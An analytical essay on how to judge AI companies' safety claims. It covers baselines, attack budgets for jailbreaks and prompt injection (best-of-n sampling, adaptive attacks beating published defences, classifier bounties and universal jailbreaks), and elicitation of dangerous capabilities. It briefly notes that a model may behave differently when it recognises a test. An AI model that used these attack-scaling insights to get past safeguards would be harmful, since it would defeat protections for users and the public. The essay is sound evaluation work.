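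Public benchmarks can be flawed. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) identifies flaws in AgentDojo and two similar tests, and provides corrected versions and new baseline results. Outsiders could find and fix those flaws because the benchmarks were public, but they can't do the same when a company claims "increased resistance" without naming a benchmark.

### OpenAI's 65% to 80%

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had improved ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, reducing replies that "fall short of our desired behavior by 65-80%". The details are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and a short technical supplement, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

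The baseline, given in a footnote, is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, seven weeks before the update. The headline range comes from OpenAI's estimates of how the model behaved in actual use. The company also reported results from an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and ratings by psychiatrists and psychologists. The table shows the reduction in poor replies as measured by each method. The reductions for the automated test are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

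| Area | In use, against August's GPT-5 | Automated test, against August's GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% (from 73% of replies to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The clinicians' figures are the lowest in every row, but their baseline was GPT-4o, an older model than the August GPT-5 used in the other comparisons. If GPT-5 had already improved on GPT-4o by August, the clinicians should have found larger reductions than the other methods. Perhaps August's GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o in these conversations, or perhaps the clinicians were stricter than OpenAI's automated graders. OpenAI doesn't give the rates behind the clinicians' percentages, so readers can't tell. The clinicians also agreed with one another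 only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

Building a test around conversations that existing models handled poorly also favours the new model. OpenAI built its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance this way, as it did its test of disallowed content. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of all conversations, independently of each other. In a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first fails every time and the second only 10% of the time, though neither is better overall. OpenAI reran the August model on the new tests, which is good practice and removes the effect of unlucky single replies, but not the effect of choosing topics on which the old model was weak.

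The improvement was smaller on two self-harm tests that OpenAI already had. Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% in conversations about a user's intent and from 19.5% to 11.0% in requests for instructions, reductions of 47% and 44%. The new tests may have exaggerated the gains elsewhere, or OpenAI may have put more work into areas it had neglected.

OpenAI observed the 65% reduction for suicide and self-harm in actual use while introducing "additional safeguards and the improved model", so the reduction may not be due to the model alone.

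OpenAI also estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For every 100 million weekly users, that is about 70,000, 150,000 and 150,000 people, with some overlap. OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

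A reader would also need the failure rate in ordinary use, which OpenAI didn't publish, to work out how many people still get a poor reply. If 150,000 people a week each received one reply, and 20% of those replies were poor before a 65% reduction, 10,500 people a week would still get a poor one. If the starting rate were 2%, the number would be 1,050. The 8% and 9% failure rates that remain in the automated tests can't substitute for the rate in ordinary use, because those tests are deliberately hard.

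Still, OpenAI disclosed far more than Google did about prompt injection. Anyone who read the footnote and the supplement could identify most of these problems from OpenAI's own figures.

### Claims that a model is dangerous

Companies also make relative claims about danger. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This warning also advertised the model's abilities.

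The evidence on exploitation has a good baseline. In an experiment reported by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. The paper doesn't give the exact number of attempts, but a ninety-fold difference on the same task is too large for that to matter much.

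The comparison is weaker for the discovery of flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. A stronger comparison would show how many flaws an older model finds with the same budget. VentureBeat reported in February that Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 in open-source software.

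Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the money may explain some of the rise. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget was unclear.

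Its review also includes a warning about comparisons with rivals. An early version of Mythos Preview was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in capability, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Some sceptics had relied partly on tests of the early version when they argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small or inexpensive models could find flaws that Anthropic had showcased. He gave eight of them the function containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight found it. Only one recovered the full explanation of a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. Fort works for AISLE, which has its own system for finding flaws, and he argues that the system around a model matters more than the model.

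He cautions that his tests do not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw unaided. The Decoder ran a much bolder headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

The eight correct answers also needed a baseline, the same models' answers about code without the flaw. A model that labels all code faulty will find every flaw, but it will also waste a lot of its users' time. After a reader raised this, Fort gave six of the models the repaired function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

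Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) shows how much it helps a model to be given the function that contains the flaw. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, asked five models to search the whole file containing each of two flaws, eight times per model. None found either flaw completely. On the FreeBSD example, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 together identified the flaw and part of its mechanism in 2 of 16 runs when given the whole file, and in all 16 when given only the function.

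Semgrep's test doesn't settle the matter either. It made eight attempts with a simple prompt, while Anthropic did a thousand runs in which the model could also execute the software to check suspected flaws. Neither Fort nor Semgrep tested Mythos Preview, so their results cannot show how much better it is.

### Tesla and Waymo

Carmakers have a similar choice of baselines. Tesla publishes the average distance its cars travel between crashes when drivers use its driver-assistance software, and compares it with a US average based on government data. The US average includes older cars and a different mix of roads. Drivers must supervise the software, so Tesla's figure measures the person and the software together.

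An invented example shows how much the roads can matter. Suppose drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2.5 on other roads, and do 30% of their driving on motorways. Their overall rate is 1.9 crashes per million miles. Now suppose an assistance system makes no difference to safety on either kind of road, but 90% of the miles driven with it are on motorways. Its overall rate would be 0.7, so it would appear to prevent 63% of crashes.

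Tesla also publishes figures for its own cars driven without the software. This comparison removes some differences between vehicles, but drivers may still switch the software on where driving is easier.

Waymo compares the crash rates of its driverless taxis with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. To make the match closer, it adjusts for where in each city its taxis go and for crashes that people never report to the police. These adjustments are estimates, and Waymo's own researchers made many of them. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show whether a Waymo taxi is safer than a careful driver in a new car.

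### When there is no matched baseline

Sometimes a company has nothing suitable to compare with. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as highly uncertain because of "the lack of historical and empirical data". A new kind of agent may have no predecessor, and a company may not have access to a rival's best model. Most outsiders, for example, had no access to Mythos Preview.

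In other cases a baseline is available but costs money to run. Opus 4.6 came out before anyone had published the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so Anthropic could give it the same code and the same number of runs. For OpenBSD, that might cost about another $20,000.

When a company has no good baseline, it can publish the absolute result, say which comparison is missing, and explain whether the nearest available one is likely to make the result look too good or too bad. An honest statement about an imaginary agent might read: "Attackers succeeded in 12 of 400 tasks. They succeeded in 20 of the same tasks against our previous model, and in 70 against the new model without its safeguards. We have not tested rival products, and we have no comparable figure for human assistants." The company should add that the difference between 12 and 20 could easily be due to chance, so it can't yet call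 the new agent safer than the old one.

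## Attack budgets: how hard the safeguards were tested

A company that reports 12 successful attacks in 400 tasks hasn't told readers how hard the attackers tried. Twelve successes would be worrying if the attackers were students who spent an afternoon trying, but might be reassuring if they were professionals who spent a month.

An attack budget is everything the testers had when they tried to break a safeguard. It includes the number of attempts at each goal, the hours people spent, their skill, and the money for tools, computing and prizes. It also includes their access to the system. An outsider sees only the model's answers, while a tester may know how the filters work or learn which requests they blocked. The budget also depends on whether testers may adapt their attacks in response to the defence. Testers who replay a fixed set of old attacks are running a static test, and may never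 try an attack designed for that safeguard.

A large number for one part of the attack budget can hide a small number for another. For example, a script can send 100,000 prompts without anyone devising a new attack.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

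1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of working at least once in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in a hundred attempts.

Test results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, show where this formula goes wrong. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, found that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

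| Attempts | Reported | Formula, all targets equally hard | Formula, 37% of targets unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but too high at a hundred, where it gives 99%. It fails because targets differ in difficulty. Attacks soon succeed against the easy ones, so most of the later attempts are against the hard ones. The last column shows an invented mix in which attacks never work on 37% of the targets and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of working. A single attempt still succeeds 4.7% of the time on average, but the share of targets successfully attacked levels off at 63%.

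Other mixes of easy and hard targets would also fit the reported figures. If each attempt on the hardest 37% had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the results up to a hundred attempts would look almost the same, but 10,000 attempts would break 86% of the targets instead of 63%. Readers therefore need results at several budgets, and can't safely extrapolate beyond the largest one tested.

Press accounts disagree about which test produced the Opus 4.5 figures. VentureBeat, in *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, attributed them to coding tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. But in its Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reports the results of those tests as 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200, with extended thinking on. The figures for one, ten and a hundred attempts came from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a collection of attacks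 that had worked on several models.

Anthropic charted that benchmark twice, once for injections hidden in outside material and once with jailbreaks and direct attacks added. The 4.7% probably comes from the broader version, because Mowshowitz quotes it in *Claude Opus 4.5* just after saying that direct attacks still often worked. VentureBeat also compared the 63% with a 70% figure for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 in coding, but Shade had reached that figure with 200 attempts rather than 100.

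Results at a single attack budget can also mislead about a safeguard. When Shade attacked Sonnet 4.5 as it operated a computer, the safeguards cut the attack success rate at one attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. At 200 attempts, the rate was 85.7% without safeguards and 92.9% with them. That rise may be chance, since the percentages fit 12 and 13 tasks out of 14, but the safeguards had no visible benefit against an attacker who made 200 attempts.

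For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published a shorter curve, from a newer Gray Swan benchmark. The success rate was 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at fifteen. The curve stops there, before it has clearly begun to flatten. There were five successes in 7,124 runs, from which the formula gives about 7% at a hundred attempts if all targets are equally hard, and less if they aren't.

### The best of 392

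Unequal budgets can decide which of two methods appears more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two ways to jailbreak Meta's Llama 2, in which researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. The researchers had generated 392 answers to each harmful request with their own method and kept the one that looked most successful, but had generated only one answer per request with the established method.

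If a single answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. The established method had its own budget of 500 rounds of refinement, but the researchers tested only the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of those 500 versions instead and counting a success if any worked.

They also repeated part of the experiment, generating 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% under most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose substantially under some of them. To see how this can happen, suppose that under one setting 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% for both a single answer and the best of 49. If every request instead succeeds a fifth of the time under another setting, the rate for a single answer is still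 20%, but the rate for the best of 49 is almost 100%.

Simply repeating a request can work nearly as often as an elaborate attack. Another team had compared 17 jailbreak methods on a small version of Llama 2, allowing about 50 tries for each request. The best method succeeded on 88% of requests, and most of the others on less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model 50 times each without a jailbreak, and got at least one apparent success on 83% of them. The gap between 83% and 88% is not exact, because the two teams used different judges and some of the requests were harmless.

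Allowing more tries makes an attack look stronger and a safeguard look weaker, so someone selling either one has a reason to choose the number that favors it. If a company reports only the single-attempt rate, that figure may be accurate, but only for attackers who stop after one try.

### Attackers who adapt

More attempts help an attacker, but studying the defence can help even more. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose attacks to suit each defence and used plenty of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

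Static attacks on two of the defences succeeded as little as 1% of the time on AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Meta used for LlamaFirewall. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found a successful attack in every scenario, including those where the static attacks had all failed.

They list the LlamaFirewall paper among those that relied on fixed sets of known attacks. Meta's results are still good evidence that the filters stop attacks of that kind, but weak evidence that they would stop an attacker who knows about the filters and tries to get around them.

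The 90% figure comes from attacks that Nasr and colleagues thought most likely to work on each defence. They did not try to find out how small an attack budget would have been enough. They also tested each defence alone, whereas companies often combine several. Their results are a reason to distrust a near-zero rate from a static test, but they don't show that a company's full set of safeguards would fail 90% of the time.

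More recent tests of commercial models had similar results. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (June 2026) ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on 7,826 harmful goals and had three AI judges vote on each apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Static disguises almost never worked, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

Anthropic's September card is the clearest case because it reports results for two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan trained the stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with extended thinking on, with and without the probes that look for injected instructions.

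| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 2.05% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.42% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.39% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 0.09% | 15.76% |

The models were the same in both tests, but the stronger attacker's success rates were at least six times as high in every column. Opus 5 looked more than three times as safe as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but less safe against the stronger one. Sonnet 5's probes removed more than two-thirds of the older attacker's successes but only about a fifth of the stronger attacker's.

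Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast. Gray Swan trains Shade on the same scenarios it will face and gives it 200 attempts at each, which few real attackers could arrange. Anthropic has still made the harder test its main coding benchmark, even though this makes its numbers look much worse. Even Shade has less than a full adaptive budget in one respect. Anthropic explains that Gray Swan trained the older attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the new ones. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself might have done better.

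The same is true of the browser test in which no attack got past Fable 5.1 with auto mode on. Testers developed those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied them to newer models, with ten attempts in each environment. In its browser test of Opus 4.5 a year earlier, Anthropic had given an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The Fable 5.1 result is evidence that auto mode stops attacks developed against an older model, but attackers who could practise against auto mode would be a harder test.

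Anthropic acknowledges this effect in Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which gave Fable 5.1 its 1.0% at fifteen attempts. Gray Swan collects the attacks in public competitions, and the models targeted in them usually score worse because people tailored attacks to them. Anthropic now leaves those models out, which makes the comparison fairer, but every remaining model, including Fable 5.1, faces attacks that people wrote for other models.

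### Hours, people and prizes

Companies often describe human testing in hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the most detailed accounts. It covers filters that Anthropic trains from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and describes a bounty programme in which people tried to make a protected model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of questions in a field.

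Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's summary uses the cautious figure of "over 3,000". No one submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Participants knew more than an ordinary attacker would, because Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed. But 4,720 hours is only about 26 per active participant. The $95,000 that Anthropic paid out comes to roughly $20 an hour, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Half the detail was also enough for a payment, so participants had no financial reason to seek more.

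One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault that let some text through after the filter had flagged it, and did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a jailbreak is just as useful to an attacker whichever part of the system failed.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of the automated attacks they tested it with. The paper's summary includes both the 3,000 hours and the 0.38%, so a hurried reader could easily think both figures describe the same system.

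Anthropic held a public challenge with eight questions from February 3 to 10, 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had passed every level with a universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict the bounty's result, because the bounty and the challenge used different sets of questions. But Anthropic paid for a universal jailbreak two or three weeks after reporting that the bounty had gone thousands of hours without one.

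*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later tests by the number of serious attacks found per attempt. The paper counts an attack as serious if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious attacks | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
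| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The production version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so unlike the 2025 prototype, it was practical to use. It also has the lowest rate of serious attacks per attempt in the table, but that rate is based on a single attack. Even if the production version were no more secure than the earlier design, a test of 198,000 attempts would find at most one serious attack about 12% of the time. If it were only as secure as the two-stage version, that would happen about half the time. The rate per attempt also falls when testers send more prompts that have no chance of working.

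Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack on the production version got it to answer all eight questions, and conclude that testers found no universal jailbreak. But in a footnote they define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions. The serious attack might have qualified under that definition.

The attackers' skill also made a difference, which hours of testing don't measure. Bounty participants did not find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The bounty results alone would have been misleading about what a capable attacker could do.

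That makes a total alone hard to interpret. OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red teaming for GPT-5 in 2025. If testers had divided that time evenly among ten kinds of misuse, each would have received 500 hours, less than a third of the 1,736 that Anthropic's testers spent on the production classifiers alone. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic cited thousands of hours of testing of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups. None of these groups found a universal jailbreak, but "thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000.

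The outside tests of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were smaller, and Anthropic describes them more precisely. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 candidate breaks, and in four of those sessions the testers got a working exploit after a less capable model supplied crucial steps. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours 10a Labs spent or how many people either firm used.

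Seventy-four hours is less than two working weeks for one person. By the rule of three, finding nothing in that time is consistent with a universal jailbreak being found as often as once every 25 hours. Testers found one serious attack on the production classifiers in 1,736 hours, and at that rate a 74-hour test would have about a 4% chance of finding one. That estimate is rough, because professionals may work faster than bounty hunters and cyberattacks are a different subject from weapons.

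Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls to the model in each run, was told when a request was blocked, and could go back and try again. In this test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan separately tried to extract answers to 100 harmful and 100 ambiguous questions, and got useful information on two of the ambiguous ones.

### Making attacks too expensive

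Anthropic says it does not expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. It doesn't need them to be, if breaking them takes more resources than likely attackers will commit.

Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why Shade's success rates overstate the danger. Real attackers usually don't know the exact setting in which an agent will read their instructions, and each further attempt makes detection more likely. Nasr and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, as is customary in security research. They want to know whether a defence works at all, and they argue that one that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors is not secure in the way encryption is.

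Both positions are reasonable, but they address different questions. A company that relies on attacks being expensive has to say how much an attack costs and whom that would deter. Testers needed 30 hours to find the serious attack on the production classifiers. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $3,000 of skilled labour, which might deter a curious teenager but not a criminal gang or a government. The public challenge gives another rough price, since Anthropic offered $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and a team produced one within eight days.

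Finding a jailbreak is the expensive part, since other people may then be able to copy it for free. A safety claim based on that cost should therefore also say how the company would notice a jailbreak in circulation and how quickly it could block it. Anthropic's scheme for grading jailbreaks partly accounts for copying, since its criteria include how easily an attacker could obtain the technique and how many tasks it works on.

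Detecting attacks makes them harder only if the company acts on what it detects. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the company closes an account after ten blocked attempts. Each account gives the attacker about a 10% chance of success, and ten accounts give 63%. The protection depends largely on how hard it is to open another account, so a safety claim should state both the limit on blocked attempts and what stops people from getting around it.

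An attack budget is harder to estimate for prompt injection, because the attacker needs no account with the AI company. Anthropic points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of hijacking the agent that read it, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. In practice, identical emails would tend to fail or succeed together, but an attacker can vary the wording. A limit on attempts per user therefore does little to stop an attacker who tries each of a thousand users once.

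A safeguard can also make a successful attack less useful. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of difficult science questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% and 32.3% under two jailbreaks designed to evade the filters. An amateur might not be able to tell which answers were wrong. But the two jailbreaks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could develop others that reduce it less. A company that relies on this effect would have to measure it again for each new jailbreak.

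## Claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A company can also argue that its model couldn't do serious harm even if every safeguard failed. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help people make biological weapons, but that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern", so only Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. A threshold is the level of ability or risk at which a company says it would act differently, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release.

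It is harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, while a hundred failures may only mean that the testers wrote poor prompts. A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability needs at least four premises:

1. The test measures the ability that would matter to someone trying to do harm.
2. The testers got the model to do its best.
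3. The result was below the threshold.
4. The company had a reason, which it has stated, for thinking that a model below the threshold couldn't do the harm.

If one of these is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test no longer shows that it is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its model has a dangerous ability, and suppose models without the ability always score below the threshold. If the test would catch a model with the ability 90% of the time, a low score reduces the chance to about 4%. If poor prompting makes the test catch such a model only half the time, a low score reduces the chance to about 18%.

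### What the tests measure

In its April 2025 system card for o3, OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It noted that the model was close to the limit of one test. On the other three, o3 matched human experts or did much better. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats, but it placed o3 below its "high" threshold without explaining what the model still couldn't do.

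OpenAI could have argued that answering questions about laboratory work is easier than guiding a beginner through it. That is plausible. A model that fails the questions probably can't guide a beginner, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to, so such tests can reassure people only when the scores are low. Once o3 had done well, OpenAI needed other evidence that the model was below the threshold.

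The answer format can affect what a test shows. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, examined a virology test on which OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 when the models had to choose one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked them to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have hidden progress because both models had reached its limit. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method when OpenAI released its results, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it.

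Anthropic gave Opus 4 a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but published no sample question. As Reed and colleagues point out, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

Sometimes a company reports a low score on a test it doesn't fully trust. In the September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports whether the model could design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The model met all five criteria for one of ten viruses, far short of the ten that Anthropic would call even a "low concern". But Anthropic warns that its scoring may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't, so it doesn't treat the low score as proof that the model lacks the ability. It plans to drop the test.

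### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions, more time or more attempts. Companies have good reason to do this well on ordinary benchmarks, because high scores help sell the model, but poor elicitation on a test of dangerous abilities makes the model look safer. As Reed and colleagues note, OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 card that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities".

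Three cases from before mid-2025 show how large the effect can be. The first involves RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks made by METR. On some of these tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 therefore differed by 0.30, ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, but didn't explain why.

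Meta used a set of cybersecurity tests to argue that a model lacked dangerous abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods for eliciting the model's abilities, the score on one group of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was still right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its original tests hadn't supported that conclusion.

Google DeepMind initially reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but later got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow for several attempts. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 in six runs has an average of 0.15, but its best run scores 0.7. The best run is more informative when users can easily tell which result is good, as when the task is to make a program run faster, but the average is more informative when they can't tell a good plan from a bad one.

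Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. It reasoned that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be made to succeed much more often. But by 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models only one attempt at AI research tasks. Even with ten attempts, a model that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all of them in about 35% of tests.

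In 2026, Anthropic described its elicitation in more detail. For the biology tests in which a refusal could look like inability, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, which lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. For a task on designing RNA sequences, it gave the model a graphics processor, two hours of tool use, a million tokens (units of text) and eight attempts. It then repeated the task with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded solutions by an older model to learn from. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, so the shorter test had understated what it could do.

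Anthropic acknowledges that getting the most scientific help from a model is "challenging and error-prone", even for experienced researchers. The helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic suspects that this version also had more pronounced weaknesses in scientific reasoning than the finished model. That would matter because the company's main argument about novel weapons depends on those weaknesses. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the finished model, but the possible difference modestly reduces its confidence. Better elicitation may also not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

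### Results and thresholds

Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry, and compared them only with results from earlier Gemini models. It concluded that the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages" in making a weapon. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the experts on three of the tests and may have equalled them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one test. Expert performance may not be the right threshold, but Google didn't say what the right threshold was.

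OpenAI's 2025 claims about cybersecurity had a similar gap. It said its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. But its Deep Research agent solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't say what score would be sufficient. Google gave no threshold for its cyber tests either, but its models scored low enough to make its conclusion believable.

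Anthropic published thresholds for many of its tests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests decided the verdict. For its tests on simulated networks, it reported only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed on two of the three networks. Anthropic had said in its report on Sonnet 3.7 that one group of biology tests was too saturated to rule anything out. In the next report, it wrote that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were below the threshold on those tests, and didn't mention the earlier warning.

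The September 2026 card is clearer. For each automated biology test, Anthropic gives a level that it would consider notable:

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA fragments that evade screening | All five criteria for all ten viruses, by at least one method | One virus |
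| RNA sequence prediction and design | 75th percentile of 57 human participants | Above |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Score of a standard protein model | Above |

Some of these levels are easier to interpret than others. The 57 participants in the RNA task came from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, so a reader knows whom the model outperformed. Anthropic also explains that the task matters because many routes to a biological weapon involve designing sequences, although that ability alone isn't enough to make one. But Anthropic doesn't explain in this card why 0.80 is the right level for the virology tasks.

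Given results like these, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help someone make a known weapon, although it isn't fully confident that the model can. Its claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability is about a higher threshold, CB-2, which a model crosses if it can replace the world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon.

The model did well on most of the automated tests, so they can't support that claim. Anthropic relies instead on reports from people who worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the findings of published papers, and made plans that ignored the limits it had been given. Experts also rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means the rare insight of a world-leading expert. The median rating from biologists was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert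 has yet given any model a 4.

Another Anthropic exercise is less reassuring. Five teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease experts scored slightly higher overall. But the graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had the experts, and the best team without them beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic accepts that the other teams largely overcame their lack of expertise, but says the experts kept a modest advantage because they noticed technical problems, including one the model had missed.

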